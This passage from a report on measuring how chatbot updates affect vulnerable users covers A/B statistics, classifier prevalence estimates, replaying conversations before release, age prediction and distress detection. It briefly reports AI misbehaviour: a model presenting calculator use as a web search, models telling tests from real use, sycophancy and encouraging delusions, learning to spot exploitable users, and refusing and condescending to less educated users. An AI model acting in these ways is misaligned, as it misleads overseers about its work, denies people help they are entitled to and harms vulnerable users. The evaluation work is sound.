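### The average effect on the worst-affected users

Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proposes a measure of what individuals lose. In principle, one ranks all users by the update's effect on them, takes the lowest 5%, say, and averages their effects. (In finance, the same calculation for investment losses goes by the name of conditional value at risk.) For the update that helps 98% and hurts 2%, the results are:

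| Worst-affected share of users | Average effect |
|---|---|
| 2% | −2.00 |
| 5% | −0.74 |
| 10% | −0.32 |
| 42% | 0.00 |
| 100% | +0.058 |

The second row averages the 2% of users who lose 2 points with another 3% who gain 0.1. The result depends heavily on the share of users chosen, so a company should report results for several shares.

Nobody can do this ranking in practice, because each user gets only one version. In one of Kallus's examples, ratings follow the same bell curve for both versions, with a standard deviation of one point. If each user's ratings of the two versions have a correlation of 0.9, the worst-affected tenth of users lose 0.78 points on average. If the two ratings are unrelated, the worst-affected tenth lose about 2.5 points, but the test data would look the same.

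A company can rank users by the estimated effect on people like them. Kallus proves that the average effect on the worst-affected users is at least as bad as the average effect on the same share of users at the bottom of this ranking. In the earlier example where the model places all the harmed users in the bottom fifth, the average effect on that fifth is −0.11. The company would know only that the worst-affected 2% lose at least 0.11 points on average, when they actually lose 2. A clearly negative result is therefore good evidence of harm, but a result near zero may only mean that the company lacks data on the features that distinguish the harmed users.

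Kallus also derives limits on how much worse the truth could be, but they are of little use for very small groups. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point in each arm and the company knows nothing else about its users, the limit for the worst 2% is a loss of 13.9 points, even though the largest possible loss on a five-star scale is 4 points.

When outcomes are yes/no, measuring the average effect on the worst-affected users adds little information. Kallus shows that it can then be calculated from the share of users harmed and the average effect across all users. For example, if 1% of users go from satisfied to dissatisfied, the average effect on the worst-affected 5% is −0.2.

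### The worst segment

A simpler measure is the result for the segment that did worst. It is easy to understand and stops gains elsewhere from hiding a loss, but it is very unstable when segments are small.

Suppose an update has no effect and a company compares 50 segments, each with 100 users per arm. The worst segment will typically appear to lose about 0.3 points. With 10,000 users per arm in each segment, the apparent loss would be only 0.03. If the segments differ in size, the worst will usually be one of the smallest, and a different segment will probably be worst in another test.

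Analysts often correct for this by pulling each segment's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. If true segment effects typically differ by 0.05 points, the usual formula keeps only 11% of the estimate from a segment of 100 users per arm. This shrinks a false loss of 0.32 points to 0.04, but it also shrinks a real loss of 2 points to 0.22, because the formula assumes that such extreme effects are very rare. Leaving out small segments can also hide real losses. The company should also look at the uncorrected results, where the 2-point loss is 14 times its standard error, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

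### LinkedIn's inequality index

A gap can open between groups that nobody thought to monitor. To catch this, LinkedIn added a measure of inequality to its A/B tests, which Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) describe in *Fairness through Experimentation*. Economists developed the measure, called the Atkinson index, to compare incomes. If $x_i$ is the number of visits by user $i$ and there are $n$ users,

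$$A = 1 - \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^{\,1-\epsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\epsilon)}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i} .$$

The index is 0 when everyone visits equally often. The number $\epsilon$ expresses how much the company dislikes inequality.

Suppose ten users each visit once a day and an update doubles their total to 20 visits a day. If everyone now visits twice a day, the Atkinson index of inequality stays at 0. If four people visit 4.5 times a day and the other six visit once every three days, the index is 0.29 when $\epsilon$, which represents aversion to inequality, is 0.5. Someone with that level of aversion would value the 20 visits the same as about 14 visits shared equally.

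To choose $\epsilon$, LinkedIn asks people to imagine a site with a million weekly visits, 95% of them from half of its users, and to say how many visits they would give up to reduce that share to 70%. Someone who would accept a drop to about 750,000 weekly visits has an $\epsilon$ of 0.5.

Every month, a team at LinkedIn examined all experiments, picked those with the largest effects on inequality and met the people who ran them. After more than a year and thousands of experiments, Saint-Jacques and colleagues report that changes with no average effect often affected some users. The effects on inequality were often unintended. One experiment, which promoted a feature, did no harm on average to the rest of the site but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Faster pages and an app for slow connections helped the least active members most.

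This is useful evidence that a large company can monitor more than averages. But the index is harder to interpret for a chatbot, because more use isn't always better. An update that harms the heaviest users and drives them away would reduce inequality. The index also doesn't track individuals, so it would fall in the example of ten users with scores of 1 to 10, even though one of them lost eight points.

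An inequality-adjusted average can also give too little weight to small groups. If everyone rates the old version 4, and the update then raises ratings by 0.1 for 98% of users and lowers them by 2 for the other 2%, the new ratings with $\epsilon$ = 0.5 are equivalent to everyone giving a 4.05, so the update still looks like an improvement. With $\epsilon$ = 3, which penalizes inequality much more heavily, they are equivalent to everyone giving a 3.97, and the update looks like a step back.

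### How many users it takes to detect a rare harm

If a company knows what harm it fears, it can count the users affected in each arm. Let $p_0$ be the share affected under the old version and $p_1$ the share under the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of users needed in each arm is about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_0)^2} .$$

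OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test needs about 33,600 users per arm to detect a doubling to 0.14%. About 24 users would show these signs under the old version and 47 under the new one. A large chatbot company can easily run a test of this size, but detecting a 10% rise, from 0.07% to 0.077%, takes about 2.35 million users per arm.

Most of these people may get good answers, so the company should also count those who get dangerous ones. If that smaller group is a tenth as common, detecting a doubling of its rate takes ten times as many users, about 336,000 per arm.

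Even if a harm affects 3 users in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 will contain no cases about 5% of the time.

### When a classifier does the counting

No one can read the conversations of 33,600 people in each arm, so companies use a classifier, a model that flags possible cases. If it finds a share $r$ of the real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of everyone else, then a true prevalence of $\theta$ appears as

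$$\text{measured prevalence} = r\theta + f(1-\theta) .$$

If the classifier finds 90% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users, the measured prevalence under the old version is 1.06% instead of the true 0.07%, and about 94% of the flagged users are false alarms. Doubling the real cases raises the measured figure only to 1.12%. The table shows how many users the company needs to detect that doubling with different classifiers.

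| Real cases found | Other users wrongly flagged | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 33,600 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 41,300 |
| 100% | 1% | 357,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 437,000 |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than finding the last 10% of cases. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Pinterest writes its labelling model's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms.

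Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true prevalence, which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{measured prevalence} - f}{r - f} .$$

It works only if the company knows the false-alarm rate $f$ very precisely. If people check 10,000 unaffected users to estimate a false-alarm rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.07% the company wants to measure. In an A/B test, false alarms cancel out if they are equally common in both arms. But if the new version's style raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.06%, psychosis will appear to have nearly doubled.

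The correction can make a large difference. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) had a model search 2,977 British police logs for signs of four kinds of vulnerability. People reviewed some of the model's decisions, and the correction lowered the estimates for all four.

Some classifiers miss most cases. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge that monitored customer transactions found only about a fifth of the known types of defect. If such a judge flags 10% of conversations, the true share of defective ones could be between 29% and 56%, depending on its false alarm rate. The judge in the study flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no formula can estimate from zero flags how many defects it missed.

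Measuring how many cases a classifier misses also takes a lot of work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) points out that it requires many real cases. To measure a detection rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a company needs about 140 real cases. At a prevalence of 0.07%, it would have to check about 200,000 randomly chosen users to find that many.

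### Reading risky conversations more often

Reviewers find more cases of harm if they concentrate on conversations that a model rates as risky. To avoid biasing the estimated rate of harm, the company then weights each conversation to correct for its higher or lower chance of selection.

Suppose that 700 of a million conversations are bad, and that 680 of those are among the 10,000 with the highest risk scores. If people review 10,000 conversations at random, they will find about seven bad ones, and the estimated prevalence of 0.07% will have a standard error of 0.026 points. If they instead review 5,000 from the risky group and 5,000 from the rest, they will find about 340. The estimate is

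$$0.01 \times \text{bad share in the risky group} + 0.99 \times \text{bad share in the rest} ,$$

and its standard error is only 0.007 points. Random sampling would need about 13 times as many reviews to be that precise.

The estimate is least reliable for harms that the risk score misses. In this example, 90% of samples would contain none of the 20 bad conversations in the low-risk group. In the other 10%, each bad conversation found would represent 198 conversations and raise the estimate by about 0.02 points. Reviewers still have to read low-risk conversations, because otherwise the company would measure only the harms its model already detects.

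Pinterest has used a system of this kind every day for over a year. Each item's chance of being sampled depends on its views and its risk score, and a language model labels the sample. According to Dobi and colleagues, this costs less than a tenth as much as human review. One daily sample also provides estimates for many segments, such as countries. Prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to rely on complaints.

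### Replaying past conversations on the new model

All of these counts require people to use the new version first. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a way OpenAI has tested to estimate them before a release. They take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour.

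Because the replayed conversations are real, the new model is unlikely to identify them as a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of those from ordinary evaluations. The method can also reveal unexpected problems. It would have shown, before GPT-5.1's release, that the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

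OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the difficult prompts OpenAI uses in its system cards.

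In the most rigorous test, on GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real results, although they had improved the method after the release. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. The table shows bad answers per 100,000 for three subjects.

| Subject | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
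| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Compared with GPT-5.2's actual rates, all three forecasts point in the wrong direction. The first is the most worrying, because a company that relied on it would have expected slightly fewer such answers and got two and a half times as many. Comparing simulations of both models may work better, because some errors affect both. For self-harm, this comparison correctly predicted a fall.

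Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't match ChatGPT's real setup closely enough. The researchers estimate that without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can probably fix much of the mismatch.

Other limits are harder to remove. The new model writes only one answer in each conversation, so the replay, like other tests on fixed messages, leaves out users' reactions. The researchers found no clear benefit from simulating more turns, but those experiments were preliminary. They also left out temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well prefer those settings for their most sensitive conversations.

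OpenAI warns that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Within a smaller group of users, the behaviour has to be much more common to be measured. If teenagers sent 2% of 300,000 replayed messages, those 6,000 messages would produce about two bad answers at GPT-5.4's actual rate for emotional reliance. A company that wants a forecast for teenagers has to replay many more of their conversations.

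Outsiders can use public conversations instead. Estimates from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Because a chatbot's answers to the same message vary, one good answer doesn't prove that the message is safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its most likely answer. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

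Ten thousand attempts per message are impractical for routine testing, so the researchers altered the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely to write an answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an answer. This gave about the same estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and the method also worked for sycophancy. But rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the risk for another. The judge's errors also limit which risks can be measured. If it wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, it can't measure a risk of one in 10,000.

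Researchers have since proposed several alternatives:

- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and spend more effort on half-written answers that seem to be heading towards harm.
- *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) takes training meant to make failures rarer and applies its effect in reverse, so that failures become common enough to measure, then works back to the real rate.
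- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) searches for the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong and tests those more often. It measured error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% to within about 1% of their value, but on benchmark questions and not on harm to users.

These methods measure risks on messages that a company already has. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how likely the worst message in a much larger set is to get a harmful answer. The method estimates the probability $p$ of a harmful answer to each test message and bases its prediction on the ten highest values. In theory, $-\ln p$ for the worst message shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold.

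Suppose the worst message in 100 has a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If $p$ is that chance, $-\ln p$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 3.9 for the worst message in 100,000, which is a 2% chance of a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst message were within a factor of ten of the true probability. A company could still use such rough forecasts to spot a danger that a small test wouldn't show. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

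The total risk can also be high even if no single message is especially dangerous. If each of a million messages has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

The forecasts assume that the test messages resemble those the chatbot will get after release. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the messages differ, and they didn't test answers to people in distress. If none of the 1,000 test messages comes from someone with psychosis, the ten worst can't be used to predict how the new version would answer such a person.

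## Identifying vulnerable users and high-stakes conversations

To test how an update treats people with psychosis, a company must be able to find them or at least write convincing examples of the messages they might send. It can group users by lasting traits, current state, how they use the chatbot or what they write about.

| Basis | Usual way to detect it | People it misses | Can an update change it? |
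|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting traits, such as age or a diagnosis | Sign-up form, ID check or prediction from behaviour | Those who lie about their age or never mention a diagnosis | No, but it can change a predicted age |
| Current state, such as distress or isolation | Classifier that reads messages, or a survey | Those who hide it or only hint at it | Yes |
| Pattern of use, such as long hours or use at night | Usage logs | People in a crisis who write very little | Yes |
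| Subject, such as suicide, medicine, money or law | Classifier that reads messages | People whose risk doesn't show in the subject | Yes, except in a new user's first message |

The last column matters because an update that moves people between segments can make the results misleading, as with conversation length. For distress, a company can compare the ratings of people who showed it in the month before the test, or count how many users in each arm show it during the test. But the company can't fairly compare the ratings of those who showed distress during the test, because a warmer version may lead more people to talk about their troubles.

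Different methods of identifying vulnerable users find different people. A search for conversations about suicide picks up a nurse writing a leaflet and misses someone with mania who asks only about a business plan. A search for heavy users picks up many programmers who are using the chatbot for work.

A company that defined heavy use by the length of a single chat would also overlook someone who opens a new one every ten minutes. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) found a similar problem with the break reminders in the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for 13- to 17-year-olds in August 2026. In nearly 2,000 prompts, testers saw two reminders, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with almost 400 prompts spread over several chats.

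Long conversations are worth testing separately because single-message tests can miss large differences between models. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and its successor, Opus 4.5, to 98.6%. In longer conversations, the figures were 56% for Opus 4.1 and 86% for Opus 4.5.

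Subjects can be too broad. Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT the same 390 mental health prompts before and after the teen launch, from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Three psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. The share of answers to these that named a hotline, a professional or another medical resource barely changed, from 77% to 74%. But the share that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. (OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model in those weeks, so the teen settings may not be the cause.)

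### Predicting age

Companies can verify someone's age from a document, estimate it from a face or infer it from behaviour. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* classes OpenAI's "age prediction" as inference. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model predicts age from how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the owner's stated age. If the company isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the protections for teenagers. Adults can remove them with a selfie or an ID check.

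ChatGPT's age-detection system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week, about 12 million would get the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teen version and didn't want to provide more personal details to leave it.

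Common Sense Media's testers posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts about topics such as puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched an account to the teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. This is too few accounts to estimate an error rate, and a week may be too short for signals that build up over time. But in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) argues that seven days is a long time for a child to go without the protections. Fowler works for the institute that ran the tests, but his complaint seems fair.

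These errors make harm to minors look smaller in an A/B test. Suppose that 10% of users are minors, and that the system misclassifies 12% of minors as adults and 5% of adults as minors. Only two thirds of the predicted minors are actually minors. If an update lowers minors' ratings by 0.3 points and raises adults' by 0.1, the measured effect on predicted minors is about −0.16. Minors misclassified as adults make up only 1.4% of the predicted adults, so they hardly affect that group's average. They also lack the teen protections, so the update may affect them differently from other minors.

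OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that the system may use the topics people discuss, among other signals, to predict their age, and that a prediction can change over time. An update that changes what people write about, or when, could therefore change their predicted age. The company should record each user's predicted age before testing the update and use that prediction throughout the test.

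Anthropic, by contrast, requires users to be at least 18, so any minors it hasn't detected appear in its data as adults. It reviews accounts whose owners say they are younger, disables those it confirms belong to minors, and is developing a classifier for subtler signs that a user is underage.

### Detecting distress

A distress classifier needs a definition of distress. OpenAI writes detailed guides to sensitive conversations and has outside clinicians review them. Its guide to emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI warns that as these guides change, future figures may not be comparable with past ones. This doesn't affect comparisons within a single A/B test, because both arms use the same definitions. To compare different years, a company would have to relabel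 the old conversations using the new definitions.

The clinicians also rated more than 1,800 of the chatbot's answers as desirable or undesirable, and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how many answers they rated undesirable. Two people who each rated half of the answers undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time, but they would agree 68% of the time if they each did so for a fifth. A company should therefore have several clinicians rate each answer, without telling them which version produced it.

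Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on suicide, and a banner then shows users where to find help. Including fiction makes sense because a novelist loses little by seeing a banner, and a suicidal person may present a request as a story. In an A/B test, however, the same classifier would put writers in the same segment as people in danger. If an update improved the fiction, the segment's average could hide worse answers to everyone else in it.

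Common Sense Media also tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alert came. The only four alerts came from two accounts on which testers had been having such conversations for weeks. OpenAI said that alerts start working about three hours after the accounts are linked, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

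Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. That is plausible, but the pattern could also be due to chance. The two older accounts produced four alerts from 792 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, or one per 198. At that rate, testers who sent 240 such prompts from the new accounts would get no alerts about 30% of the time. Either way, the alerts missed nearly all of the prompts. OpenAI may detect more distress than it reports to parents, so its internal classifier could be better than the alerts.

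To find out how many cases a classifier misses, a company can recruit a panel of users who agree to answer questions about their mental health and let researchers compare the answers with their chats. OpenAI did a similar study with MIT, which analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If 100 panel members report serious distress and the classifier flags 30 of them, it finds about 30% of such people, give or take 9 percentage points. But people in the worst state are probably the least likely to join a panel.

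Automated summaries of conversations, such as those in *Who's in Charge?*, can reveal problems that researchers hadn't thought to define. But privacy rules limited that study to single conversations, so it could miss someone whose dependence on a chatbot grows over 50 conversations that each look harmless.

Late in one of Common Sense Media's simulated conversations, when the fictional teenager hadn't slept for four days and was hearing voices, ChatGPT asked which of two answers the user preferred. A company should use its distress classifier to suppress such requests. It would then have even fewer ratings from these users, so it would need clinicians to judge the answers instead.

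### Simulated users with stated traits

A company can invent users instead of identifying real ones. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 by putting a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science or common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

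On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when no biography was given. The science results were less consistent, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not significant. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of these users' questions, compared with 3.6% without a biography. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users and less than 1% for highly educated ones.

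A language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they are caricatures and may exaggerate the results. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but a chatbot with memory may have similar information about them.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) came closer to real use by varying how the user writes. The researchers took real Chinese requests for writing help, had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency, and gave the same 5,000 prompts to 34 open-weight models. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but weak vocabulary or organisation in a prompt led to weaker answers. Each additional point for an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five.

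Those effects are small for any one aspect of fluency, but someone who writes poor English is usually weak in several. Another model rated the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55). The study didn't test the closed models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

Tests that change the language of the question give mixed results. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found no overall difference between Persian and English for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but up to a fifth of the questions switched between right and wrong when the language changed. Some of these switches are probably ordinary variation, since each model answered each question only once per language. None of these studies repeats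 the biography experiment on recent closed models, so it is unclear whether those models still treat less educated users worse.

A company could easily run that experiment on every update. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80% to 84% when the prompt includes no user biography, but lowers it from 74% to 73% when the biography describes a less educated user. If such users are 10% of the total, average accuracy still rises by 3.5 points, although the gap grows from 6 points to 11.

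Tests with simulated users can also make a model look better than tests with real conversations do. Anthropic had one model play users in worrying situations over dozens of exchanges. Opus 4.5 and two related models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouraging delusions. But Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time when Anthropic had it continue real conversations in which older models might have been sycophantic. That figure is hard to interpret, because Anthropic hadn't limited the test to conversations that needed correcting.

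### How many users are vulnerable

OpenAI's chief executive mentioned a "very small percentage" of fragile users, while the clinicians' figure was 5% to 15%. The data behind these claims measure different things, so the claims don't necessarily conflict.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.07% | ChatGPT users whose messages in one week show possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| About 0.3% | Conversations with Claude that show severe vulnerability of any kind |
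| 5% to 15% | People prone to delusional thinking, whether or not they ever become ill |
| About 20% | Young people with any of several conditions, including anxiety, depression and ADHD |

The last figure comes from Common Sense Media, which used it to argue that tests on suicide alone are too narrow.

OpenAI's figure and the clinicians' can both be right. Suppose 10% of users are prone to delusions and each has a 0.7% chance of showing signs in any week. The weekly figure is then 0.07%. If weeks are independent, about 31% of prone users, or 3% of all users, will show signs at least once in a year. The yearly share is lower if the same people keep showing signs. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many different users it flags over a year.

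If we add the users who show signs of suicidal planning or heightened attachment to ChatGPT (0.15% each), between 0.15% and 0.37% of users show at least one of these problems in a given week, depending on how much the groups overlap. OpenAI made its estimates after GPT-5 had replaced the more flattering GPT-4o, and the shares may have been different a few months earlier.

A company needs to know both the share of users who show signs of distress in a given week and the wider share who are vulnerable. It can use the weekly share to work out how many users a test must include to measure the chatbot's answers to people who are already unwell. The wider share is a better guide to how many people a bad update could hurt, because it includes people who are prone to delusions but currently well. A flattering chatbot might push them into a crisis, and no distress classifier would flag them beforehand.

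### Objections to identifying vulnerable users

The most serious objection is that searching people's private conversations for signs of illness is intrusive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's highest court has ruled that the same protection may apply to information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly, so a label like "possible mania" is probably covered.

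A company can intrude less on users' privacy by labelling conversations instead of people, keeping only the totals for each arm of the test, and deleting the labels afterwards. It can ask for consent before following anyone over time. Both choices limit what the company can learn, because totals can't show a person's gradual decline and volunteers aren't typical users. Testing with simulated users requires no personal data, so a company should start there.

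Labels can also stigmatise people, as some of the evidence above suggests. Claude condescended to users when a biography described them as less educated. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although its experts thought none of the prompts called for them. But these harms arise when a label or cue affects the chatbot's answer, and if only analysts see the label, the answers don't change.

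A company could also use the same signal to exploit people, for example by showing lonely users a subscription offer at night. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to cause significant harm, but a bad month after a breakup may not fall under any of these. A company should therefore keep the labels away from its advertising and from the rewards it uses in training. Williams and colleagues showed that models can learn to spot exploitable users by themselves, so refusing to measure vulnerability wouldn't remove the danger and would make such behaviour harder to notice.

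People also move in and out of vulnerability. Suppose an update harms only people in distress, and 60% of those who were in distress before a test are still in distress during it. The measured effect on this segment will be 60% of the effect on people who are actually in distress. The comparison between arms remains fair, but the test needs nearly three times as many users to detect the harm. The segment also leaves out people whose crisis begins during the test. The company can include them by counting dangerous conversations among all users in each arm.

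### What regulators ask companies to measure

*OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* notes that the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating how OpenAI's chatbots may harm children and teenagers. In September 2025, the commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor such harm, but it didn't prescribe a method.

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots passed in 2025, requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. In its safety protocol, Anthropic similarly says it draws on evidence-based methods to judge how specific and imminent a suicide risk is.

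A yearly count of referrals is a weak measure of safety because it would fall if fewer users were in danger, but also if an update made the chatbot worse at recognising danger or less likely to mention a hotline. To tell these apart, a regulator would need the number of conversations that called for a referral, judged the same way for the old and new versions. Neither the federal order nor the California law requires companies to make this comparison for minors or any other group.
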